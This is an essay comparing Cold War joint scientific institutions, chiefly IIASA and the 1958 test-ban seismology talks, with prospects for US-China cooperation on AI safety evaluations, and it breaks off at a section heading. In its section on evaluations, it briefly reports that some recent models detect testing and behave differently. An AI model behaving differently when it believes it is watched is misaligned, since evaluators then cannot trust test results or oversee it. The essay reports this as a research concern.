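# Cold War Joint Scientific Institutions and Their Lessons for US-China AI Safety Research

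## Why look to the Cold War for ways to share AI safety research?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Officials in both countries say they fear some of the same AI accidents, but they distrust each other. The question is what the two countries could still usefully study or test together. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question about nuclear weapons, spaceflight and disease. Between 1955 and 1991 they tried many arrangements, including exchanges of scientists, joint measurements of nuclear explosions, a docking of spacecraft in orbit and a research institute near Vienna. Some of these did useful work for years, while others produced little more than records of meetings.

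Both fear and distrust were evident in November 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentioned no military agreement but reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said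 that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

The accusations run both ways. US officials have charged China with "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China has replied that the United States wants to hold back Chinese companies and build a monopoly, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security conference on 15 September 2026 that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. In a speech on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation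 and competition* (2026) carried his remarks. Both ideas belong to the SI Dialogue, the talks on advanced AI that the two governments announced in September 2026. (US officials say "super intelligence" where Chinese officials say AI.)

An exchange of best practices could range from sharing a set of slides to having two teams run the same test on the same model and argue over the result. These forms of exchange require very different amounts of trust, money and disclosure. The Cold War is the best-known case of rivals who tried the whole range.

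### The basic AI terms

AI safety research is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control, the least familiar of these, as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the technical work into four areas: assessing how likely and how severe harms are, developing systems that behave as specified, monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei,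 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese and US experts can therefore agree on what needs studying, though a list of priorities requires very little of its signatories.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. Testers might set a model a series of hacking exercises, or compare how far novices get with a hazardous task with the model's help and with only the internet. The results depend heavily on which tools the model had, how hard the testers pushed it and what they counted as success. Some recent models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which Casper and colleagues treat as a threat to the validity of evaluations. Two competent laboratories can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. If they belong to rival states, each may mistake a difference in method for bad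 faith.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public. Users can alter the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies have sought wide adoption of open-weight ones. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A dangerous capability that appears in a closed American model may therefore appear within a year in an open-weight model that anyone in either country can download.

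This is the main reason to expect common interests. Casper and colleagues call some safety research an "area of mutual interest" and point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information on aviation safety. The comparison is a little generous, because Boeing and Airbus work under regulators that recognise much of each other's certification, and neither firm suspects the other of preparing for war.

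Dual-use knowledge or equipment is useful both for the agreed peaceful or protective purpose and for gaining a military or commercial advantage. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. This counts as a safety technique, but it also makes models perform better. Evaluations pose a different problem, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon contains information about building one, and a state that shares the test may reveal some of what it knows.

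### From talking to a shared institute

Bucknall and colleagues find several reasons in the history of strategic technology for a state to take such risks with a rival. Some dangers cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. A country that leads in a technology may give a rival a safety device because the rival's accidents threaten both countries. Rivals may also want to know more about each other's activities so that neither misreads the other and escalates by mistake. Sometimes a project costs more than one state will pay. Cost matters less for AI safety than it did for space stations, but the other reasons apply fairly directly.

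The forms that cooperation can take run from loose to tight:

| Form | What the two sides do | Cold War case |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Meet and talk, without a shared technical task | Pugwash conferences of scientists, from 1957 |
| Exchange of scientists | Send researchers to work in each other's laboratories | US-Soviet exchange agreement, 1958 |
| Parallel research with shared results | Work separately on one problem and swap data or methods | Weather satellite data, under a 1962 agreement |
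| Joint measurement | Measure the same thing with methods both accept | Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear tests, 1988 |
| Joint project | Divide the work of building one thing | Apollo-Soyuz docking in orbit, 1975 |
| Standing institute | Employ researchers from both sides under one director and budget | International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded 1972 |

Diplomats also classify dialogue by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. Joint measurement matters most for verification, which is the use of technical methods to check that another state is doing what it promised.

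Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, and they collaborate when they pursue it jointly. A ministerial statement of shared intent is coordination, while the joint testing exercise of the American and British AI safety institutes was collaboration. In the table, the dividing line falls between parallel research and joint measurement. Exchanges of scientists fit this division badly, since a visiting physicist may collaborate closely with the host laboratory while the two governments only issue visas.

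A joint technical body is a standing arrangement in which experts from rival states do technical work together, whether as an institute, an expert group or a shared project. Dialogue alone does not qualify. Closer collaboration does not always expose more secrets, because exposure also depends on how sensitive the subject is. Economists who share a building for years while modelling energy demand may reveal less than seismologists who spend a week at a weapons test site. A government can choose how closely its experts collaborate and how sensitive their subject is independently of each other.

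### Durable and hollow

Two tests apply to every case. A body is durable if it kept working through at least one serious political crisis between its members. It is hollow if its agreements stayed in force and its members kept meeting, but it produced little technical work that anyone used. Work counts as used if someone outside the body relied on it, as when negotiators wrote a measurement method into a treaty, doctors gave a vaccine, or engineers built to a common standard. Holding meetings and publishing papers do not count by themselves. For AI, the equivalent would be a developer or government tester adopting a jointly designed evaluation.

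A joint institution can fail the test of durability and still produce work that people use. The United States let its space agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in 1982, after martial law in Poland, so the agreement was not durable as a framework between governments. But specialists from the two countries had jointly published a text on space biology and medicine in the 1970s. The governments created five new working groups in 1987, and Reichhardt's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* reported that members of the first group to meet spent six days in Moscow and agreed, among other things, to update that text. This plan is modest evidence that specialists were still using it.

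An agreement can also fail while it stays in force, and this attracts less notice. Cancelling an agreement makes a diplomatic statement and keeping it requires almost nothing, so a joint commission can approve work plans year after year while no laboratory changes what it does. Several of the science agreements that the US and Soviet governments signed between 1972 and 1974 stayed in force through the early 1980s even as activity under them shrank, so counting surviving agreements would overstate their success.

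Bucknall and colleagues credit the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. But it took place when US-Soviet relations were good and improving, and it never faced a crisis, so we can't know whether it would have survived one. The SI Dialogue is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge either its usefulness or its ability to survive a crisis.

### US-Soviet relations, 1955 to 1991

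The thaw followed Stalin's death in 1953. American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva in July 1955, the first such summit in ten years, and in January 1958 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement on exchanges that included scientists. Crises repeatedly interrupted the thaw. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and in October 1962 the dispute over Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The missile crisis made agreement easier for a while. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

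Historians call the period from the late 1960s to 1979 détente, French for relaxation. Its high point was the Moscow summit of May 1972, where Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. The two countries also signed agreements on space, health, the environment, and science and technology that week. IIASA was founded that October, and the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft docked in July 1975. Détente was already weakening by 1978, when a Soviet court sentenced the physicist Yuri Orlov to a labour camp for his human rights work and many American scientists cut back their Soviet contacts in protest.

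Arrangements that began under détente faced a hard test of durability from late 1979 to 1983. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter responded by asking the Senate to delay its vote on a second missile treaty, restricting grain sales and leading a boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics. In January 1980 the Soviet authorities sent Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, into internal exile, which angered Western scientists at least as much as the war did. Ronald Reagan added sanctions after the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981. Relations reached their low point in 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in November.

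Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. The two governments signed a new space agreement in April 1987, and in December they signed a treaty abolishing all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In August and September 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

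### Limits of the comparison

The Cold War offers only a handful of cases, too few for statistical analysis, and each differed from the others in several ways at once. Most of the accessible evidence is American. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) is typical: it was written for the US Congress, so it focused on what the United States stood to gain or lose. People also remember the Apollo-Soyuz handshake in orbit better than a working group that faded away, so any collection of famous examples overrepresents successes.

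AI differs from Cold War technologies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. The usual objections Hatz collected are that AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies do much of the development, software is hard to detect from outside, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz responds that a precedent can be useful without a close match, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That seems right for cautionary lessons, but it gives much less support for copying a whole institution, since a copy works only if the conditions that sustained the original are also present.

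The term "Cold War" is also a problem, because Chinese officials use it as a reproach that stands for containment. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for cooperation with China on safety and for continued limits on its chip purchases. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News noted. An American official who proposed a joint laboratory modelled on US-Soviet cooperation would be wise to describe it without referring to the Cold War.

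## How did Americans and Soviets come to run a research institute together, and why did it last?

IIASA was the closest scientific cooperation the United States and the Soviet Union tried. It occupied a palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, and for its first ten years the two countries paid equal shares of its costs. Its subject was systems analysis, the use of mathematical models to study how the parts of a large problem, such as a continent's energy supply, affect one another.

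*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives a detailed account of the negotiations. McDonald interviewed several of IIASA's founders, including the chief Soviet negotiator, but relied mostly on American documents and calls the result an American perspective. The account of Soviet motives therefore rests mainly on what two Soviet participants remembered in 1996. McDonald also judges the institute favourably, but as someone who worked there.

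### From a White House policy to a charter

The idea came from "bridge-building", a policy that President Lyndon Johnson's advisers set out in April 1966 in a memorandum mostly about nuclear planning. They appear to have hoped that contact with the West would soften the Soviet system, or make its break-up less dangerous. In June a group of officials under Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, suggested an East-West foundation or university where Eastern Europeans could learn farming, business administration and modern management. Dean Rusk, the serving secretary of state, feared that this would undercut the American refusal to recognise East Germany, and Johnson put the idea off. In December he asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then president of the Ford Foundation, to sound out other governments.

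By then the proposal had changed from a school where the West would teach the East to an institute that the Soviets could join as equals. Francis Bator, the White House aide who kept the proposal alive, now described an institution for problems that all advanced economies shared, such as running hospitals, subways and factories or cleaning up water. After visiting five European capitals in 1967, Bundy circulated a report that argued for the institute purely on its scientific merits and never mentioned bridge-building.

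Bundy's counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy chairman of the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology and son-in-law of the premier, Aleksei Kosygin. Gvishiani wanted modern forecasting methods for Soviet economic planning. He also knew that his superiors would welcome any arrangement that raised East Germany's international standing. Kosygin and Johnson spoke briefly about the proposed centre when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. McDonald thinks the goodwill from this summit helped a great deal.

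The first planning meeting took place at the University of Sussex in June 1968, without the Soviets. The British hosts had invited West Germans but no East Germans. At the last moment Moscow cabled that the Soviet, Polish and East German delegations would stay away because of tension over Berlin. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist who attended and later became IIASA's first director, recalled in a 1992 talk that the Western delegates met anyway and considered going ahead alone, but decided nobody would take such an institute seriously. He remembered hearing nothing more from Gvishiani until November. But McDonald found a letter of 12 July in which Gvishiani assured Bundy of continuing Soviet interest, so the break lasted weeks rather than months. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August had no visible effect on the talks.

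Talks in Moscow on 10 and 11 July 1969 (Raiffa placed them in June) made little progress until Gvishiani, Bundy and a few others went for a walk in the woods. They came back with the decisive agreement that the institute would work in English, be based in Britain, and have an American director under a Soviet council chairman. Sir Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, left the location and the division of posts out of his written record. A member of the later American team told McDonald that nobody had told their leader about this oral agreement, though the team expected the posts to be divided that way anyway.

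President Richard Nixon's administration kept the project but replaced Bundy as negotiator. Bundy had served Democratic presidents, and Raiffa recalled that both he and Henry Kissinger thought sending him would embarrass a Republican White House. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, took over, and working out the details took another three years. Representatives of twelve scientific organisations founded the institute at the Royal Society in London on 3 and 4 October 1972.

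### The problem behind each rule

East Germany was the hardest problem. Moscow wanted it admitted on equal terms, while Washington and Bonn would not sign anything that implied recognition of it as a state. The negotiators therefore made the institute non-governmental, with academies and similar bodies as members rather than states. Governments still supplied most of the money. The American share passed from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body. William Rogers, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, assured the president that American officials had kept West German sensitivities in mind and had tried to preserve the institute's non-governmental character. Non-governmental status also helped Gvishiani at home by keeping the Soviet Foreign Ministry largely out of the matter, which gave him more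 room to negotiate and later made it easier to send good scientists.

Bundy also brought in other countries early. An institute with only two member countries would have attracted fewer eminent researchers, and a single dispute between them could have closed it. When the Americans insisted on including Japan, and Canada joined too, the founders added Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia to keep the blocs balanced.

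The division of posts settled a dispute about control by giving each side the post it valued more. Soviet negotiators wanted a powerful council in which national organisations had a say, and the Americans wanted a director free to hire and to shape the research. Some distrust remained, and Alexander Letov, the Soviet deputy director, had to countersign every cheque that Raiffa wrote. With Letov in Moscow and Raiffa in Massachusetts, a payment of $50 could take three weeks. Raiffa got round the delay by spending from $300,000 provided by the Ford Foundation and then asking the council to replace the money, which it always did.

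Gvishiani himself suggested working in English. He believed that arguments over language had ruined more international ventures than anything else. According to the Canadian signatory, Gvishiani announced the rule at the first council meeting without inviting discussion. When the Soviet member began to speak in Russian, Gvishiani stopped him after one sentence, then cited that example to silence a French member who had begun in French.

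The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the budget, and the other members split the rest equally. The Soviets paid in convertible currency, which the institute could spend in the West. Under this arrangement, neither large power could treat the other as a guest. East Germany insisted on paying as much as West Germany, and Bulgaria ended up paying as much as Japan. Raiffa recalled annual contributions of $2 million from each large power, but records from 1970 show a planned total of $3 million, with $1 million from each. Rogers also told Nixon that the National Science Foundation had budgeted $1 million for the first American share and that the Soviets had agreed to match it. The documents from the time are better evidence than Raiffa's recollection, and he may have been remembering a later year, since Soviet dues had reached $1.92 million by 1982.

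Austria became the host by elimination. The plan for a British site collapsed after London expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats in the early 1970s. France offered historic rooms at Fontainebleau, but when Raiffa asked about blackboards and computers, he learned that nothing could be changed. France also needed a treaty between governments before it could exempt the institute from tax, which brought back the problem of East Germany. Austria could grant the exemption without a treaty, and its site was cheaper. American academics surveyed by Bundy's team had ranked Vienna very low, and some Jewish scientists worried about antisemitism there. A working group nevertheless chose Laxenburg in a divided vote on 6 September 1972.

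The rules on staffing protected the quality of the research. Western negotiators refused to let governments choose the staff they sent. The charter left appointments to the director but guaranteed each member organisation that at least one of its nominees would be chosen. In practice, the Soviet academy submitted long lists of candidates for the institute to choose from, and added names if nobody was suitable. This compromise took about six months to reach. By the time Raiffa left in 1975, the restriction had lapsed, partly because Soviet officials had seen that weak candidates did not stay long and brought back little of value.

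Researchers came on fixed terms, usually a year or two. Raiffa doubted that good Westerners would move to Austria for life, and every permanent Western post would have required a permanent Eastern one, filled by a candidate he had no way to judge beforehand. The Soviets asked for a minimum of two years, but Gvishiani accepted shorter terms after several Soviet appointments went badly.

The founders agreed very early to leave out military and strategic subjects. The institute did no confidential work, so there was little for a spy to steal. Raiffa kept no secret files and never locked his office. He favoured long-range questions because governments were less likely to interfere with them, and he set up a group on mathematical methods where researchers could take refuge if governments did interfere. He said he proposed the name "applied systems analysis" because "nobody will know what it means",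 after every clearer title had drawn an objection.

Publication caused a similar dispute. Eastern members and the Japanese wanted national organisations to approve papers before they appeared. The institute avoided this by printing a notice on each publication that the views were the authors' own.

The voting rules took years to negotiate. Under the October 1971 draft, a council decision needed a simple majority that included three-quarters of the founding members. With twelve founders, that meant nine votes, so either the five Eastern members or the seven others could block any decision by voting together. Raiffa remembered only one real vote, on the location. On everything else, the members talked until they had a text they could all sign. But McDonald judges that neither bloc would have joined without a veto.

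The United States prohibited the export of advanced computers to the Soviet Union. In May 1970 Gvishiani's team gave Handler a paper, marked as a confidential annex for him alone, hinting that Moscow might join only if the institute was exempt from the embargo. Handler's side chose not to treat the hint seriously, the Soviets chose not to repeat it, and the request never reached the charter. That saved the negotiation, but it left the question of Soviet access to Western computers for a less friendly administration to raise.

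### What the researchers produced

The clearest example of institute work that outsiders used is RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a computer model of acid rain. Sulphur from power stations in one country falls as acid on the forests and lakes of others, so governments negotiating cuts need a shared estimate of where the pollution goes. From 1986 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe used RAINS as its main scientific support for negotiations under the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. This account comes from McDonald, an IIASA employee, but it is a specific claim about a named model and a named negotiating body. The commission began using RAINS while the White House was refusing to support the institute.

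The energy programme was the largest of the 1970s. It began in 1973, after the first oil shock, under the German physicist Wolf Häfele, and ended with a two-volume study of the world's long-term energy supply, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981). McDonald lists it among the accomplishments that attracted particular praise but names no government or company that acted on it. Despite its size, it is therefore a weaker example than RAINS of research that was put to use.

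An ecology group under the Canadian scientist C.S. Holling studied outbreaks of spruce budworm, an insect that strips North American forests. The work grew into a general approach to natural resources in which managers treat each policy as an experiment and adjust it as they learn. Holling gave some of the credit to the younger researchers he and other senior scientists had brought along.

In 1989 Stanislav Shatalin, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, encouraged IIASA to bring Eastern and Western economists and officials together to discuss reforming the Soviet economy. Gorbachev used little of the resulting work, but Boris Yeltsin used more of it, and in November 1991 he appointed Petr Aven, a member of the project, as Russia's minister of foreign economic relations.

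IIASA's *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026) credits a conference the institute held in 1978 with helping to prepare the way for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. This claim is plausible but weaker than some others, because the panel was founded ten years after the conference and many other organisations were at work in between.

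The National Science Foundation commissioned outside assessments of the institute between 1976 and 1980, and later reviewers examined the whole programme in rotation. Every review found some projects to praise and others to strengthen or end, and every review led to further support. McDonald also considers the institute a success at bridge-building, because Eastern and Western scientists worked together for years largely without interference. But he found little evidence that what they learned about each other systematically reached policymakers. Zuckerman was harsher in his 1988 autobiography, writing that "there is little to boast about" on the hope of better East-West understanding.

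### Washington withdraws

In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official who handled IIASA's external relations, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, but resigned at once to limit the damage and went home. Ronald Reagan had become president that January and was replacing bridge-building with pressure on the Soviet Union. His first budget halved the National Science Foundation's money for international programmes, and the foundation chose to drop IIASA, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the funds for 1982. The administration removed them again for 1983, this time also citing national security.

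On 20 March 1982, Reagan wrote to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, that American support for IIASA could not continue beyond that year. The letter is in *International Institute for Applied System Analysis*, a declassified file at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. Reagan said that funds were limited and had better uses. He also complained that the Soviets and Eastern Europeans had used IIASA to gain more access to Western scientists, techniques and data banks than Washington would normally approve, and had given nothing comparable in return. He cited the espionage case too, and said that the Soviet-sponsored repression in Poland made these problems particularly concerning.

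People who saw the secret evidence on espionage disagreed about it. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay in the institute. Members of Congress doubted that the facts supported a security concern but left the judgment to the president. McDonald reports that some insiders thought the classified record amply justified leaving, while others thought it an embarrassment to American intelligence. Raiffa had knowingly tolerated staff who probably had intelligence ties, and McDonald thinks those from the Eastern bloc mostly watched their own compatriots.

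The complaint about reciprocity was better founded than the talk of spies suggests. The United States led the world in systems methods, so an open institute was bound to give more to the side that was behind. Influential people in both countries had wanted this in 1972, believing that the Soviets would learn from the Americans and that everyone would gain, but a later policy treated it as an abuse.

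### How the institute survived

American membership survived the withdrawal of government support because the member was the National Academy of Sciences, not the government. A group of IIASA's American supporters, including Raiffa and the lawyer Charles Maechling, had been organising since December 1981. When the National Academy gave notice, they persuaded the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, to take its place from 1 January 1983. The society raised $1.15 million from foundations and companies for that year, 57 per cent of the American dues. McDonald notes that no other member organisation in IIASA's history replaced a complete loss of government money in this way, and attributes the American success to the wealth and interests of the country's private foundations.

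Other members could also have ended the institute. Britain dropped out after the Royal Society left and no successor could find the money. French support began a long decline. In Moscow, officials asked why the Soviet Union should pay when the American government did not, and they decided at a high level to withdraw. Gvishiani gathered party secretaries to lobby Guri Marchuk, his new superior. Marchuk came to support staying and then convinced Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982. The Soviet academy kept paying its 1982 sum each year but refused the annual increases, while the Americans paid about half of what they owed. In 1987 the council formally changed the scale of dues to fit what members were paying.

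American government money returned slowly. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz allowed federal support for projects after case-by-case review. Congress then set aside $500,000, and the National Science Foundation proposed to spend it on subjects such as environmental monitoring, population ageing and the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. The declassified file shows that in 1986 the State Department was ready to agree on conditions, but the National Security Council, which had heard new objections from Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, demanded its own review.

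An intelligence assessment in the same file raised the possibility that the modelling work could have military uses and that Soviet researchers might gain access to supercomputers. It concluded that IIASA could not deny them access because of how the institute was organised. The State Department singled out one benefit to the United States, a possible gain in theoretical mathematics, where the Soviets were strong. Research on civilian subjects still posed a dual-use problem, because a method for optimising one complicated system may also work for another.

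The White House rejected the grant in March 1987. In a newspaper column, Donella Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist who had worked with colleagues at IIASA, called the spying charge laughable and the institute's computers antiquated. She was an advocate, but she was right that anyone could read the institute's research. The National Science Foundation funded later proposals with grants that rose from $455,000 in fiscal year 1987 to $845,000 in 1989, but each review took more than a year.

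Meadows put the cancelled American contribution at $2.3 million and wrote that the Soviets paid the same, but McDonald put the Soviet payment at $1.92 million. Meadows was probably quoting the official rate of the mid-1980s, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was paying. The council raised the official dues by about 5 per cent a year from 1983 to cover Austrian inflation, which brought them from $1.92 million to about $2.35 million by 1986.

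The US government reversed its position on IIASA in 1989. At a conference that November, George H.W. Bush's administration refused to accept targets for greenhouse gases, saying too little was known about the costs, and it then wanted international centres to study the question. The American Academy had warned that it would leave IIASA unless the government decided by the end of the year whether to pay full dues. Fear of the Soviet Union was also fading fast. An official recalled that "fifty folks" from the Defense Department used to turn up to oppose the institute whenever it was on an agenda, but no longer did. The institute had also rearranged its international computer links and let two American security experts inspect them. On 28 December the president's science adviser called to say that Bush wanted the United States to take part.

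Accounts differ on when the United States withdrew and returned because they count different events. The White House decided to withdraw in 1982 and its funding ended at the end of that year, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the withdrawal to 1983. McDonald counts seven years without White House support, up to Bush's decision to return in 1989. According to the American Academy, full government funding resumed only in 1992, so the gap in full funding lasted about nine years.

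| Years | American member | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1982 | National Academy of Sciences | National Science Foundation, full dues |
| 1983–1986 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Foundations and companies, part of the dues |
| 1987–1991 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Private donors and growing federal grants |
| 1992–2003 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | US government, full contribution |
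| 2003–2026 | National Academies | National Science Foundation |
| From 2026 | National Science Foundation | National Science Foundation |

### Did IIASA last because it avoided contested subjects?

Considerable evidence supports this criticism. In 1974 Raiffa proposed a summer exercise in which scientists would build models for the law of the sea negotiations, such as one of the economics of seabed mining. The council rejected it as too political. The Americans wanted a project on population, but Gvishiani said the subject would cause trouble at home, so the institute avoided it until Soviet reviewers complained that it was missing. Raiffa and Gvishiani then worked it into a project on food. Zuckerman threatened to withdraw the Royal Society if IIASA built models of the world's future, so the institute held conferences on other people's models instead. McDonald, too, considers the early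 agreement to avoid strategic topics essential.

But this caution did not protect the institute when relations collapsed. Reagan's reasons for leaving concerned money, technology, spies and Poland, and most would have applied whatever the researchers studied. IIASA survived 1982 because its American membership could pass from one private body to another, rich foundations were willing to fund it, and it had enough other members for the council to be patient. It also needed Gvishiani's continued influence in Moscow after Kosygin's death. Harmless subjects probably made each of these easier, since foundations are more willing to fund research on forests than on missiles.

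The institute also took on more contentious subjects over time. Governments were still disputing acid rain when they began to use RAINS, and by the 1990s the council took work on climate and population negotiations almost for granted. The record therefore supports starting with subjects that no ministry will fight over and moving closer to negotiations once members trust the staff. It offers no evidence that an institute could have survived if it had begun with weapons or any other subject at the centre of the rivalry.

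In his own lessons, McDonald puts less weight on subject matter. He stresses strong political backing at the start, first-rate researchers, non-governmental status, several member countries, and a balance of posts, vetoes and research interests. He adds that having two dominant powers may have made the institute more stable than having more would have. His main regret is that the founders neglected the national organisations. The people who created the institute also defended it at home, but when they moved on, few of their successors had the influence or interest to do so. The founders had also assumed that contributions would rise once the experiment worked, which Raiffa called "a terrible error". McDonald recommends that future founders seek more support from industry and philanthropists, and do more training and public outreach.

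### The American, Chinese and Russian members today

The United States, China and Russia all belong to IIASA. IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 member organisations at the end of 2025, including the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Russian Academy of Sciences, which took over the Soviet academy's membership. Ukraine's academy is also a member, as are organisations from Iran and Israel. The American membership has passed from the National Academies to the National Science Foundation, which IIASA's *United States of America* names as the current member. This means a US government agency is the member for the first time. The arrangement is simpler, but it removes the separation between government and member that kept the United States in IIASA in 1983.

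Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the institute again. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian academy, but IIASA kept it as a member. IIASA's *Pleas for peace* reported that the institute's director at the time, Albert van Jaarsveld, argued publicly against cutting all scientific ties. The Russian membership survived this second rupture, though a seat on the council does not show how much joint work continues.

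Money is a more immediate worry. Members' contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025 and now supply about 27 per cent of income. Most of the rest comes from contracts and grants. In Raiffa's day, the feeling was that money tied to particular projects should not exceed a quarter of the budget. The National Science Foundation's *Support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* provides $4.19 million for five years of American contributions, or about $840,000 a year. That is less than half of what the Soviet academy paid in 1982, even before adjusting for inflation. China, which was not among the founders, is doubling its contribution from 2026.

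## How did rivals learn to measure each other's nuclear tests?

IIASA's founders kept weapons out of the institute, but seismologists from the same countries argued from 1958 until the 1990s over how to identify and measure underground nuclear tests. A nuclear bomb that explodes deep underground shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so a state checking a ban on such tests must use records made far away to tell the two apart. To check a limit on the size of tests, it must also estimate the yield, the energy an explosion releases. Yield is measured in kilotons (kt), and one kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT.

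Explosions and earthquakes both send P waves, the fastest seismic waves, through the Earth's interior. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, so the ground first moves upward at some distant stations and downward at others. Seismologists can easily read this first movement when the event is large. The signal from a small event may barely rise above the vibration from wind, ocean waves and traffic, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones.

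### The Geneva experts of 1958

The American government wanted a working system of controls before it would stop testing, while the Soviet government wanted the ban first. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a test ban was a political question, but gave way in May 1958 after Eisenhower described such studies as "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the two governments understood this sentence differently. The Soviets thought a treaty would follow and the experts only had to prepare it, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, whereas the State Department sent three fairly junior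 observers.

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They had little trouble working out how to detect explosions in the air and the sea, which give off sound, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, and the experts had just one underground nuclear test to study, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada called Rainier.

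The size of the monitoring network depended on how small an explosion it had to detect. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Western experts replied that a country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires at its own stations, so that the record showed the first movement as downward instead of upward. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations, a number Fedorov called unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to examine the unidentified events, which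 Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

Both delegations recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but they did not settle who could order an inspection. The Western experts wanted every suspicious event to be inspected. The Soviet experts wanted a control commission to decide case by case, and each member to have a veto.

### How new data divided the experts

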